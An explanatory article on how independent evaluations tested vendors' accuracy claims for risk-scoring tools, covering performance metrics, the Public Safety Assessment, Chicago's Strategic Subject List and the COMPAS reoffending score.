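# When vendors' effectiveness claims for risk-scoring systems failed independent evaluation

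## What a risk score claims and how to test the claim

A risk score is a number or category that ranks people or places by the estimated chance of a stated outcome, such as a defendant missing a court date, a patient developing a dangerous infection or a benefit claim being fraudulent. Police forces, courts, hospitals and welfare agencies use these scores to decide whom to watch, detain, treat or investigate. The vendor is whoever built or sold the score, which may be a company, a university or an agency's own analysts. The deployer is the organisation that uses it.

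Vendors publish figures on how well their risk-scoring systems work. Independent evaluators, meaning people who did not build, sell or run the system, have checked some of these figures. They found that several well-known products performed worse than advertised or did something other than what buyers thought the claim meant. This can happen without anyone lying, because a phrase like "90% accurate" leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know.

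### From old records to a decision

Developers start with past cases and pick an outcome label, the recorded event that stands in for what they want to predict. They then look for previously recorded facts that tended to go with that event, and give each fact a weight. The weights may be part of a machine-learning model or listed on a single sheet of paper. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in the courts, reports that most criminal-justice tools still use older statistical methods.

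One of the best-known risk scores, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), can be worked out by hand. It helps American judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) prints the whole points table. Researchers chose the tool's nine factors using 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. Suppose a 21-year-old defendant already had a charge pending, has one earlier misdemeanour conviction and missed one court hearing last year. On the scale for new criminal activity, the defendant gets two points for age, three for the pending charge, one for the conviction and one for the missed hearing. The total is seven out of a possible 13, which another table converts to a grade from one to six.

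A score of seven points is meaningful only alongside the rate at which earlier defendants with that score went on to have the outcome, because the points are not a probability. The Foundation's document calls that outcome "new criminal activity". APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a web page from the organisation that publishes guides to the tool, calls it "new criminal arrest" and counts any arrest during release, including one by citation or summons. The newer name is more accurate because the outcome includes arrests of innocent people and excludes crimes that nobody reports.

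Each court system still has to write a local policy that matches grades to release conditions. Any such policy includes a threshold, the score above which a case is flagged for different treatment. A lower threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms, so where to set it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors who choose advanced surgery at any risk above 10% are accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. They cannot determine from data whether that ratio is acceptable.

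APPR also associates the PSA with "improved pretrial outcomes" where courts adopt it alongside other reforms. That is a different kind of statement from saying that the tool predicts missed hearings, and the qualifiers are doing a lot of work. Sales material often runs together four claims:

- the score ranks cases well;
- the flagged cases are mostly true;
- the score beats what staff already do;
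- using the score improves outcomes.

Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a tool used in courts can predict reoffending without doing better than judges. It can also do better than judges on its own but change nothing when judges receive it as advice.

### "The score ranks cases well"

The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Pick at random one person who had the outcome and one who did not. The AUC is the chance that the first has the higher score:

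AUC = pairs in which the true case scores higher ÷ all pairs of one true case and one other case

Tied pairs count as half, guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The curve in the name plots the share of true cases caught against the share of other people wrongly flagged, as the threshold moves across the scale. A systematic review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six American pretrial tools, including the PSA. These tools therefore rank people better than guessing would, but they put roughly three pairs in ten in the wrong order.

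Because the AUC summarizes performance across every possible threshold, it doesn't measure how well a model performs at the one threshold a deployer will use. *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) shows this with ten imaginary cases, five positive and five negative. One model ranks them with an AUC of 0.84 and another with an AUC of 0.64. But when the threshold is set in the middle of the ranking, the first model classifies six of the ten cases correctly and the second classifies eight correctly.

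The AUC is also blind to whether the stated risks are right. If a model says 40%, about 40 in every 100 such people should turn out to have the outcome. This property is calibration, and its crudest check is a ratio:

observed cases ÷ predicted cases, which should be close to 1

Van Calster and colleagues found that the tumour model had an excellent AUC of 0.91 in new patients, but that these patients had 23% more cancers than it predicted. They add that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, even though no patient would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery. In criminal justice, few validation studies report calibration.

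A ranking claim can be tested with records alone, provided they are the right ones. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What is Validation?* describes the common method, which is to take 1,000 past defendants, build the model on a random 500 and test it on the other 500. This guards against a model that fits only the data it was built on. It does not show that the model will work in the next county or in five years' time, since both halves come from the same place and period. Showing that requires external validation, a test on people, places or periods that were not used to build the system. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, stress that the evaluator must apply the model as it stands, without refitting it, and must give it only the information users will have at the time. For example, a model meant for use before surgery can't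 draw on notes made during the operation. Including such information in a test is called leakage, and it will make the model look more accurate than it is.

### "The flagged cases are mostly true"

Once a threshold is set, each case falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the tool flags it and whether the person has the outcome. Suppose a tool screens 100,000 people, of whom 1% (the base rate) have the outcome. It flags 80% of the people who have the outcome and 10% of those who don't.

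| | Has the outcome | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 800 (true positives, TP) | 9,900 (false positives, FP) |
| **Not flagged** | 200 (false negatives, FN) | 89,100 (true negatives, TN) |

The standard measures are all ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 800 ÷ 1,000 = 80% |
| False positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 9,900 ÷ 99,000 = 10% |
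| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 800 ÷ 10,700 = 7.5% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) ÷ everyone | 89,900 ÷ 100,000 = 89.9% |
| Lift over the whole population | precision ÷ base rate | 7.5% ÷ 1% = 7.5 |

A vendor could truthfully call this tool 90% accurate, even though more than twelve in thirteen of its flags are false alarms. The accuracy figure comes almost entirely from the 89,100 people the tool correctly did not flag, and a tool that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate. The high share of false alarms doesn't show in the AUC either. For a tool with only two outputs, flag and no flag, the AUC is (1 + 0.80 − 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.85, well above the range for the pretrial tools.

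People find this calculation hard, even when their job requires it. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* (2023), a paper on teaching test interpretation, gives the example of a mammogram with 90% sensitivity and a 9% false positive rate, used in a group of women of whom 1% have breast cancer. A woman who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having cancer. Most physicians do not know how to work this out, according to research the paper cites. The calculation is easier with counts of people, as in the table above, than with percentages.

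The trouble comes from the base rate. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the general formula, which in the terms used here reads:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

Keep the tool exactly as it is, with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate, and move it among populations of 100,000:

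| Base rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80 | 9,990 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 800 | 9,900 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 9,000 | 47% |
| 30% | 24,000 | 7,000 | 77% |

A vendor who tests a fraud detector on files that were already suspicious, then sells it for screening every claimant, can truthfully report that 77% of its flags are correct, even though the figure falls to 7.5% or lower in use. Even this estimate may be too generous, because it assumes that sensitivity and the false positive rate stay the same, and in practice they often change too. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes a hypothetical test for bacterial infection that performs very well when researchers compare hospital patients who have obvious infections with patients from an orthopaedic clinic. At a base rate of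 10%, a family doctor who relied on those results would expect 78% of positive tests to be correct, but figures from the general population give 50%.

Sensitivity alone is just as easy to oversell, since a tool can catch nearly every case by flagging nearly everyone. In a prostate-cancer study that Monaghan and colleagues use as their example, the test caught 98% of the significant cancers by flagging 1,889 of 2,162 men. Its precision was 26%, meaning that 26% of the flagged men had a significant cancer, compared with 23% of all the men in the study.

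Lift compares precision with the base rate. *Lift Up and Act! Classifier Performance in Resource-Constrained Applications* (2019) defines it as the rate of true cases in the top-scored group divided by the rate in the whole test set. It suits an agency that can act on only a few hundred names. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a paper on criminal-justice tools, warns that a model chosen for its AUC may be inferior on lift. The figure depends heavily on the comparison group, though. In the worked example, flagged people have the outcome 7.5 times as often as the population at large and 33 times as often as the people the tool did not flag. The second figure sounds more impressive, but both describe a tool whose flags are wrong 92% of the time.

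Whether 7.5% is acceptable depends on the consequences of a flag and of a miss. Twelve false alarms per true case may be acceptable if a flag leads to a friendly phone call and a miss leads to a death, but probably not if a flag leads to a frozen benefit or a police visit. At the surgeons' ratio of nine false alarms to one true case, it would take 1,100 true cases to offset the 9,900 false alarms. The tool finds only 800, so the deployer would do better to switch it off. A buyer therefore needs an external validation at the threshold and base rate of actual use, with all four counts published.

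### "The score beats what staff already do"

Nurses, judges and caseworkers made these predictions long before software did. An alarm that goes off for patients whom doctors are already treating may have a high AUC and still add nothing. The important comparison, which is harder to make than it looks, is between the score's predictions and the staff's on the same cases.

The main obstacle to testing a risk score is that staff decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. If a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Laboratory studies avoid it by asking volunteers to predict reoffending from short written profiles of past defendants, but reading a profile is very different from assessing a defendant in court. Other researchers use court records. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues,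 whose study Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, relied on the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. They used the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges to learn what happens to people whom strict judges would have jailed. In their simulation, an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%.

The researchers had built that model for their study. The PSA, which courts use, did less well in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, gave a judge the PSA's output in a random selection of bail hearings and withheld it in the rest. They could not observe how every defendant would have behaved if released, but because the cases were assigned at random, this unknown was the same in both groups and canceled out when they subtracted one error rate from the other.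 They could also calculate limits on how well the tool would have done alone. Its recommendations were worse than the judge's own decisions at identifying who would miss court or commit a violent crime, mostly because they would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. A trial of one judge in one county is weak evidence about judges in general, but it does show that a tool with a respectable validation record can make worse decisions than the judge it is supposed to help.

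### "Using the score improves outcomes"

Records alone are not enough to test this claim. The test requires a controlled trial in which researchers randomly assign some staff or cases to get the score and others to go without it, then compare what happened to the people concerned.

*Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) describes a randomised trial of a risk score for nausea after surgery. The team adapted the model to their own hospital in Utrecht and checked it there, then randomised 79 anaesthetists, who treated more than 12,000 patients. Anaesthetists who saw the predicted risk on their screens gave more anti-nausea drugs, but their patients were sick just as often as the other anaesthetists' patients. In a second study, the team added a treatment recommendation to the predicted risk, and nausea fell. That study compared periods before and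 after the change, which is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. But both studies used the same model, so its accuracy can't explain why only the second found a benefit.

In Dane County the judge agreed with the PSA about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but made no fewer mistakes. Two trials in child protection had better results. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial of 4,681 reported families in one American county. For a randomly chosen group of these families, the social workers deciding whom to investigate could look up a score from 1 to 20. Hospital admissions for injury fell by 21% among the children in that group, even though the workers did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Notes from their meetings suggest that having the score left them freer to think about what had recently changed in a family. A university centre at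 Princeton funded the work, but the study belongs to a research programme that the score's developer helps to lead, so it isn't fully independent. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) found fewer later reports of maltreatment in a trial covering 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. There the supervisors did increase services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk.

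Trials like these are expensive, and Kappen and colleagues note that only a very small proportion of medical prediction models has ever gone through one. A deployer choosing a product will usually have an AUC, perhaps a precision figure, and a brochure about lives saved. It is then unclear whose evaluation to trust. The vendor knows the system best but has the most to gain from a good result, and designers tend to report better results for their own tools than independent researchers find. The deployer holds the outcome records but may want to defend its purchase. Outsiders have less at stake but often cannot get the data.

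## Chicago's list of people likely to shoot or be shot

In 2012 the Chicago Police Department began scoring named individuals by their risk of involvement in gun violence, and called the result the Strategic Subject List. Most forecasting software in American police forces instead predicted where crime would happen. The vendor was the Illinois Institute of Technology (IIT), where a team under Miles Wernick built the model with federal grants. Researchers from the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, evaluated the first version. The police gave them the scores and arrest histories of 873,281 people, data that outsiders often lack.

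### From co-arrests to 426 names

The model grew out of research by Yale professor Andrew Papachristos, who had found that people with social ties to homicide victims were more likely to become victims themselves. Police files don't record friendships, so the model relied on records of who had been arrested together. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), the RAND evaluation, explains how IIT turned those records into a score. A person had a first-degree link to each past co-arrestee who later became a homicide victim. A second-degree link ran through a third person. For example, Adam had one to Carl if Adam had been arrested with Ben, Ben had also been arrested with Carl, and Carl was later murdered. The model counted both kinds of link over five years and gave recent ones more weight. It used no other information, including whether the person had been shot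 before.

IIT then fitted a quadratic curve to these counts, so each extra link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before. The curve was steepest for people with the most links, and there were few such people to check it against. For some people with many links, the estimated risk of being murdered within two years was thousands of times the general public's. A random Chicagoan's risk over two years was roughly 0.03%, so a multiplier of 3,500 would imply a probability above 100%. Saunders and colleagues thought these extreme values reflected the shape of the curve more than people's actual risk. To deal with the problem, IIT capped the multiplier and labelled everyone at the cap "500+".

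The police planned to list the 20 highest scorers in each district from this ranking, plus everyone at "500+". Staff at the department's Deployment Operations Center then went through the names and used their own intelligence to decide who belonged. Twenty names from each of the 22 districts would make 440, but the list that went out on March 26, 2013 had 426. It left out some people with very high scores and included others with lower ones, partly because some districts had few high scorers. Testing the list therefore means testing the model and the police's edits together.

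The model estimated who would be murdered, but the department treated the people on the list as "persons of interest". It left each district commander to decide what to do about them.

### "We are looking at the right people"

By 2016 the department was publicly citing the list as evidence that it knew who was behind the city's violence. Miller (2016) reported in *More on CPD's "strategic subject list"* that Superintendent Eddie Johnson, the head of the department, blamed much of the violence on about 1,300 people on the list. About 78% of the year's homicide victims and 84% of its nonfatal shooting victims were on it. In an interview for Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago's top cop addresses Memorial Day violence, summer crime* after a violent holiday weekend that May, Johnson said the list had included 80% of the people shot and every identified offender, and concluded that "we are looking at the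 right people".

These shares are sensitivities, so they mean little without the length of the list. The lengths police mentioned don't fit them. Chicago had 773 homicides in 2016. If 78% of the victims had come from a fixed group of 1,300 people, about 600 of them would have died in a single year. In June 2017, Upturn (2017), an organisation that had been following the programme, was still asking whether "on the list" meant 426 people, 1,400 or 30,000.

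The number of people with a score was far larger than any of these. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) put it at 398,684 for version 5, which was in use by August 2016. That is equivalent to about one in seven residents. The model scored everyone police had arrested in a four-year period, whether or not they had any history of violence.

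A list that long could contain most of the victims even if no model had been used to make it. In the year that Saunders and colleagues studied, 79% of Chicago's homicide victims had a criminal history, so a list of everyone with a criminal record would have included about the same share of victims as the 78% Johnson cited for the city's list. The comparison is rough, since the years differ and version 5 covered only recent arrests, but it suggests that the 78% figure is weak evidence for the model.

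The figures for suspects are also weak because police used the list to look for suspects. Department staff told the RAND team that after a shooting they checked people on the list as possible culprits. If detectives look there first, more of the people they arrest will be on the list, however good or bad the predictions are. The same problem affects the figure from a 2016 drug and gang raid, because police chose whom to raid. According to a news report quoted by Upturn, police said that 117 of the 140 people arrested were on the list.

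Chicago magazine pointed out in August 2016 that nobody outside the department could verify such claims, because the names and the formula were secret. The city later published the scores without names, allowing a partial check. The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) compared the scores with Johnson's statement that about 1,400 people were responsible for much of the violence. The 1,400 highest scorers accounted for less than 20% of the city's gun violence in 2016.

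In the model's favor, the same analysis found that over a third of the people with the maximum score of 500 were involved in a shooting or murder in 2016, compared with roughly one in 180 of everyone scored. The newspaper thought this supported Wernick's statement that a third of the top 400 would be involved in a shooting within 18 months. But according to the City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List*, the official description of the data, the scores drew on records up to July 31, 2016, and people's scores went up after they were shot. Some of the people at the top were therefore there because of the shootings that the analysis counted as successful predictions. The New York Times considered the effect small, but it can only have made the model look more accurate. If the scores had dated from before the year began, the top 1,400 would probably have accounted for even less of the violence.

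### What RAND tested

The RAND study evaluated version 1 over the year after its release. The National Institute of Justice, a federal agency, funded both the study and the model. Saunders and colleagues could not run a randomised trial because the department refused to leave people off the list at random. They instead used two weaker designs, one for the whole city and one for the people on the list.

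To test for a citywide effect, the evaluators modelled monthly homicides from 2004 onwards, allowing for seasonal swings, and looked for a change when the list came into use in April 2013. They found 3.9 fewer homicides a month, in a city that averaged 38, which on its own would have looked like a success. They then repeated the calculation with false start dates, because a fall caused by the list should not have appeared before the list existed. Each of the six months before April gave a larger fall than April did, and the largest, 6.3 a month, was in February. Homicides were already dropping, and the list had no visible effect on the trend.

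For individuals, the researchers needed people who resembled those on the list but were not on it. The police's untidy selection helped here, since it had left out plenty of people with similar scores. The team started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim, and estimated each person's probability *p* of being listed, given their age, arrests, police contacts, links and score. Each unlisted person then counted in the comparison according to this weight:

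weight = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

Someone with an even chance of being listed gets a weight of 1, and someone with a 1% chance gets about 0.01. Most of the 17,754 people were so unlike those on the list that they received almost no weight, and the whole weighted group provided as much information as 273 people would. The listed group still had higher scores (269 on average, against 209), so the researchers adjusted for that difference too. These were the results after a year, as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The ranges were calculated from the paper's standard errors.

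| Outcome within a year | Odds for listed people ÷ odds for comparison group | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.75 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.28 to 3.9 |
| Arrest for a murder | 1.57 | 0.64 to 3.9 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.24 to 6.7 |

Being on the list had no detectable effect on anyone's chance of being shot or killed, but the estimates are so imprecise that it could have cut the odds of being murdered by two-thirds or tripled them. RAND's *Pitfalls of Predictive Policing* (2016), a commentary for the general public, summed up the result as "It didn't work", a firmer conclusion than the data support. A better reason to doubt that the list protected anyone is that the police did little with it.

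The only clear difference was in arrests for shootings, and it was based on just nine people from the list and five from the matched group. Saunders and colleagues considered whether the list had provoked violence. They knew the shooting date for only five of the nine arrests, and one of those five shootings happened before the list came out. They thought it more likely that detectives were using the list to find suspects, as department staff had told them. But according to Chicago magazine, Johnson had said only a month before the study appeared that police were not using the list to target people for arrest.

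To learn what commanders were doing with the list, the researchers also held 43 interviews across all 22 districts and observed 48 presentations at CompStat meetings, where commanders answer to their superiors for crime in their areas. Nobody mentioned the list in 68.8% of the presentations, and in another 12.5% someone only acknowledged it. Seven districts sent officers to find the people on it, ten told officers to make contact if they noticed them, and five did some of each. Listed people were about 50% more likely than the comparison group to have an officer record a street contact with them. Only one district made a formal offer of help, through visits and letters. The researchers questioned whether this counted as a prevention strategy.

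### Three names out of 405

Chicago had 405 homicides in the year after the list came out, and the study found that three of the victims were on it. The list's sensitivity was therefore 0.7%. Its precision was also 0.7%, since three of the 426 people listed were murdered.

Whether 0.7% is high depends on the comparison group, as it always does with lift:

| Compared with | Their homicide rate | Listed people's rate was higher by |
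|---|---|---|
| Unlisted people with a link to a homicide victim | 0.36% | 2 times |
| People with an arrest record but no link | 0.03% | 24 times |
| All Chicagoans | 0.015% | 47 times |
| Residents with no criminal record | 0.003% | 233 times |

Saunders and colleagues describe the last figure as a comparison with "the average Chicago resident", but they used their rate for residents without a criminal record. The paper's discussion also gives the murder rate among unlisted associates as 0.036%, but its own counts, 64 deaths among 17,754 people, work out to 0.36%. Correcting this error lowers listed people's risk of being murdered from about 20 times that of unlisted associates to about twice, and even that ratio is uncertain because only three listed people were killed.

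Whether the model's risk multipliers were right also depends on the comparison group. The average score on the list was 269. If that meant 269 times the risk of an average Chicagoan, we would expect about 17 of the 426 people listed to be murdered within the year. If it meant 269 times the risk of a resident with no record, we would expect three or four, which is close to what happened. A commander could easily have read the score the first way and overestimated the danger fivefold.

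### "We are now using Version 5"

The Chicago Police Department replied within days in *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016). It accepted that the programme had shown no benefit in its first months but denied that this counted against the model. It mainly argued that RAND had not evaluated the model itself and that the version in the study was obsolete. It said Version 5 was "more than 3 times as accurate", relied on people's own recent history of violence instead of their co-arrests, and made the RAND findings "no longer relevant".

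Saunders and colleagues tested whether using the list improved outcomes, and they state that they did not assess the model's validity. The count of three victims in 405 bears on how well the list predicted homicides, but it covers one year and a selection that the police had edited, so it would be unfair to treat it as a full validation of IIT's work.

The second point is weaker, partly because "accurate" could mean several things. The one published figure to compare it with comes from a 2015 report by Wernick and Jonathan Lewin, a senior Chicago police official, cited by Saunders and colleagues. They reported that 29% of the top 400 people in a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. The nearest equivalent for version 1 is that 6.8% of the people listed were shot, or arrested for a shooting, within 12 months. At that rate, the 18-month figure would be about 10%, so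 a roughly threefold improvement is plausible. The 29% figure, if correct, is impressive for such a rare event, but it came from the vendor and the police. Some of the gain may also be because it covers the model's actual top 400, while version 1's figure covers a list that police had altered.

Even a threefold improvement in accuracy would prevent few homicides. RAND's commentary gave the example of a list twice as accurate, combined with a police programme that prevented 30% of the murders it targeted. The list would include six future victims a year, and the programme would save fewer than two of them. With three times the accuracy, the list would include nine and the programme would save about three, in a city with more than 400 homicides. These figures exclude nonfatal shootings, which are more common, so the full benefit would be larger. Jessica Saunders, the study's lead author, told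 Chicago magazine that "it almost doesn't matter how good the list is" if police don't know what to do with it. The department responded that it now made home visits in every district, with community members and social services.

The release also said that the model did not use "which gang he or she is a member of". The Inspector General later listed gang affiliation among the inputs to version 5. Both statements can be true if the model used whether someone was in a gang but not which gang, a distinction few readers of the release would have guessed.

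### Nobody tested the replacement

The argument that a newer version makes earlier findings out of date depends on evidence for the newer version. In January 2020 the Chicago Office of Inspector General reported that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated versions 2, 3, 4 or 5. The 2016 release had mentioned "repeated quantitative evaluations" showing very accurate results. IIT may have run some, but those would be the vendor's own evaluations. A vendor who updates faster than outsiders can publish can always call the latest study out of date, and the Chicago study appeared in print more than three years after the list was released.

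The Inspector General found that the police did not update version 5's scores from August 2016 until January 2019. During that time, people arrested for the first time had no score, and people who had stayed out of trouble kept their old ones. People who had been shot but never arrested also had no score, because the system tracked people by arrest number. The only training material for commanders described version 3. One commander believed that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but 16.3% were confirmed members. The Inspector General called the scores "unreliable", meaning unfit for operational use, and did not test how well they predicted shootings.

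In January 2019 the Chicago Police Department replaced the list with version 6, renamed the Crime and Victimization Risk Model. It sorted people into five tiers, and the department published a probability for each one, which the old 0-to-500 scale had lacked. According to the department, people in the top tier had a 27–35% chance of being shot, killed or arrested for a shooting or homicide within 18 months. Outsiders could have tested the calibration of these probabilities by counting outcomes after 18 months, but the programme lasted less than ten months. The department stated that "under no circumstance" did the model enter into enforcement decisions. Yet the Inspector General found that, as late as August 2019, the standing order for a programme of tougher prosecution for repeat offenders still referred to the old scores, which commanders could use as one of ten criteria.

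The police had also hired RAND to evaluate versions 5 and 6, but a full evaluation never happened. *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, a presentation to the National Academies by John Hollywood, a co-author of the 2016 study, reports that no plan for acting on version 6 emerged, and that the department stopped work on it and asked RAND to study its real-time crime centres instead. RAND reviewed the model in 2019, without detailed information about the formula. According to the Associated Press' *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*, the reviewers thought the model might well identify people at higher risk of becoming victims, but that its scores went out of date too quickly to be useful to police.

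Hollywood was blunter, calling the models "operationally unsuitable". They mostly predicted victims, and officers couldn't tell from a high score why a person was in danger or what would help. The models were also run months or years apart, though the risk of being shot can change much faster. Hollywood described the forecasts as statistically valid, but the performance figures for version 6 were self-reported and the police never validated them. Researchers outside the project have since shown that Chicago's police records can identify people at very high risk of being shot, so the basic idea had some merit.

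The department shut the programme down on November 1, 2019, a month after its federal grants, which totalled $3.8 million, ended. That August, when the police told the Inspector General they planned to stop, they still had not received the model itself from IIT and could not have run it on their own.

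## COMPAS, a commercial score for reoffending

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial product that scores defendants and prisoners by their risk of reoffending. Northpointe, now called equivant, first developed it in 1998, and hundreds of American jurisdictions have used it for decisions before trial, at sentencing and in prison. Unlike Chicago's police list, versions of which were replaced before outsiders could test them, COMPAS stayed on the market long enough for universities, state agencies and journalists to check it many times. Most of them found that it ranked people about as well as the vendor had reported, but there was disagreement over whether the ranking was fair to black defendants and whether it was any better than a stranger's guess.

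### From an interview to a decile

A full COMPAS assessment has 137 questions. About a third of the information comes from official records, a third from a questionnaire the defendant completes and a third from a scripted interview, according to Blomberg, Bales and colleagues in *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (2010). The software sorts the answers into more than forty scales. Most describe a person's problems, such as debt or drug use, and help staff plan treatment. Only a few are risk scales, which predict a new offence, a new violent offence or a missed court date.

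The risk scales use a small part of the questionnaire. The violence scale, for example, has five inputs: history of violence, history of breaking release conditions, problems with work or education, current age and age at first arrest. Northpointe has published the inputs but keeps their weights secret. Severson notes in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026) that outsiders therefore can't fully reproduce how a person's answers become a score.

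The weighted answers add up to a raw score, which means little on its own. According to its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), Northpointe compares the score with those of a norm group, drawn from over 30,000 assessments made in 2004 and 2005 at prisons, jails, and parole and probation offices. It ranks the group's raw scores and divides them into ten equal parts, or deciles. Someone in the fourth decile scores higher than 30% of the norm group and lower than 60% of it. Deciles 1 to 4 usually count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

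A decile ranks a person's risk only against other people in the criminal justice system and, like the PSA's points, is not a probability. Each agency chooses its own norm group, such as prisoners only, so the same answers can produce a 5 in one place and a 7 in another. By design, 40% of the norm group is rated low risk and 30% high risk. Among the defendants Blomberg and colleagues studied in Broward County, Florida, 57% were rated low risk and 18% high risk.

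These were the results for each score in Broward County a year after defendants left jail to await trial:

| COMPAS score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a new arrest | 12% | 16% | 22% | 28% | 31% | 40% | 45% | 58% | 64% | 62% |

People who scored 10 were about five times as likely to have a new arrest as people who scored 1, but nearly four in ten of those who scored 10 had no new arrest.

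### The AUC held up

The vendor's main published evidence came from the tool's developers. Brennan, Dieterich and Ehret (2009), in *Evaluating the Predictive Validity of the Compas Risk and Needs Assessment System*, tested COMPAS on 2,328 people entering probation and concluded that it was at least equal to other major instruments. They reported a concordance of 0.68 overall, 0.69 for white people and 0.67 for black people. Concordance is a version of the AUC that also takes account of how soon people reoffend, and it is interpreted the same way. They also cited a rule of thumb that an AUC of 0.70 or more usually indicates satisfactory accuracy, and their overall figure was just below that.

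The largest outside test was in California, where the prison department had adopted COMPAS for planning parole. Zhang, Roberts and Farabee (2014), in *An Analysis of Prisoner Reentry and Parole Risk Using COMPAS*, followed 91,334 parolees for up to two years and found an AUC of 0.70 for any new arrest. New York State's criminal justice agency, DCJS, found an AUC of 0.71 for people on probation, but its test wasn't fully independent because it was already using the tool.

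Blomberg and colleagues at Florida State University did their study for the Broward County sheriff, using his office's records. They reported new arrests by risk band for the 2,518 people they could follow for a year: 276 of the 1,523 at low risk, 232 of the 605 at medium risk and 238 of the 390 at high risk. These numbers give an AUC of about 0.69.

ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, then obtained two later years of scores from the same county through a public records request. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, found a concordance of 0.66 on the ten-point scale and 0.64 using only the low, medium and high bands. That September, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three researchers from outside the company, reanalysed ProPublica's findings in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They reported an AUC of 0.71, according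 to the essay *Recidivism and the Failure of AUC*.

| Evaluation | Who was scored | AUC or concordance |
|---|---|---|
| Brennan and colleagues (vendor) | 2,328 people entering probation | 0.68 |
| DCJS (deployer) | New York probationers | 0.71 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 91,334 California parolees | 0.70 |
| Blomberg and colleagues | 2,518 Broward defendants | 0.69, calculated from three bands |
| Larson and colleagues | 10,314 Broward defendants | 0.66, or 0.64 on three bands |
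| Flores and colleagues | Broward defendants | 0.71 |

The largest shortfall from the vendor's figure is 0.04, and some of that comes from grouping ten scores into three bands. Most free tools perform about as well. COMPAS performs in the middle of the range for American pretrial tools, including the hand-scored PSA.

In *The LSI-R And The Compas* (2008), Fass, Heilbrun and colleagues studied 975 men released from New Jersey prisons and found that the validity of both COMPAS and a rival product, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), was inconsistent across ethnic groups. In California, COMPAS predicted violence less well than arrests in general, for which it reached 0.70. In Broward County, 12.5% of people rated high risk for violence were arrested for a violent crime within a year, compared with 3.0% of those rated low risk, but seven in eight people rated high risk had no such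 arrest.

In their outside evaluation, Blomberg and colleagues nevertheless credited COMPAS with "high levels of accuracy" for new arrests, violence and missed court dates. That was too generous, especially for missed court dates. When they compared neighbouring scores, the higher score had no higher rate of missed hearings in 23 of 50 cases. Their tables are also inconsistent. In one, 54.6% of defendants missed court within six months, while in another no score group had a rate above 18.1%.

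### Two fairness measures that conflict

Larson and colleagues were mainly interested in race. They took the 11,757 people whom Broward County had scored before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to court records. When they checked 400 of the matches by hand, just under 4% were wrong. They counted a medium or high score as a flag because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in those scores than in low ones. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court.

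| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate: share flagged among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Share not flagged among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Precision: share with a new arrest among people flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the top two rows. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among those who did, white defendants were far more likely than black defendants to have received a low score.

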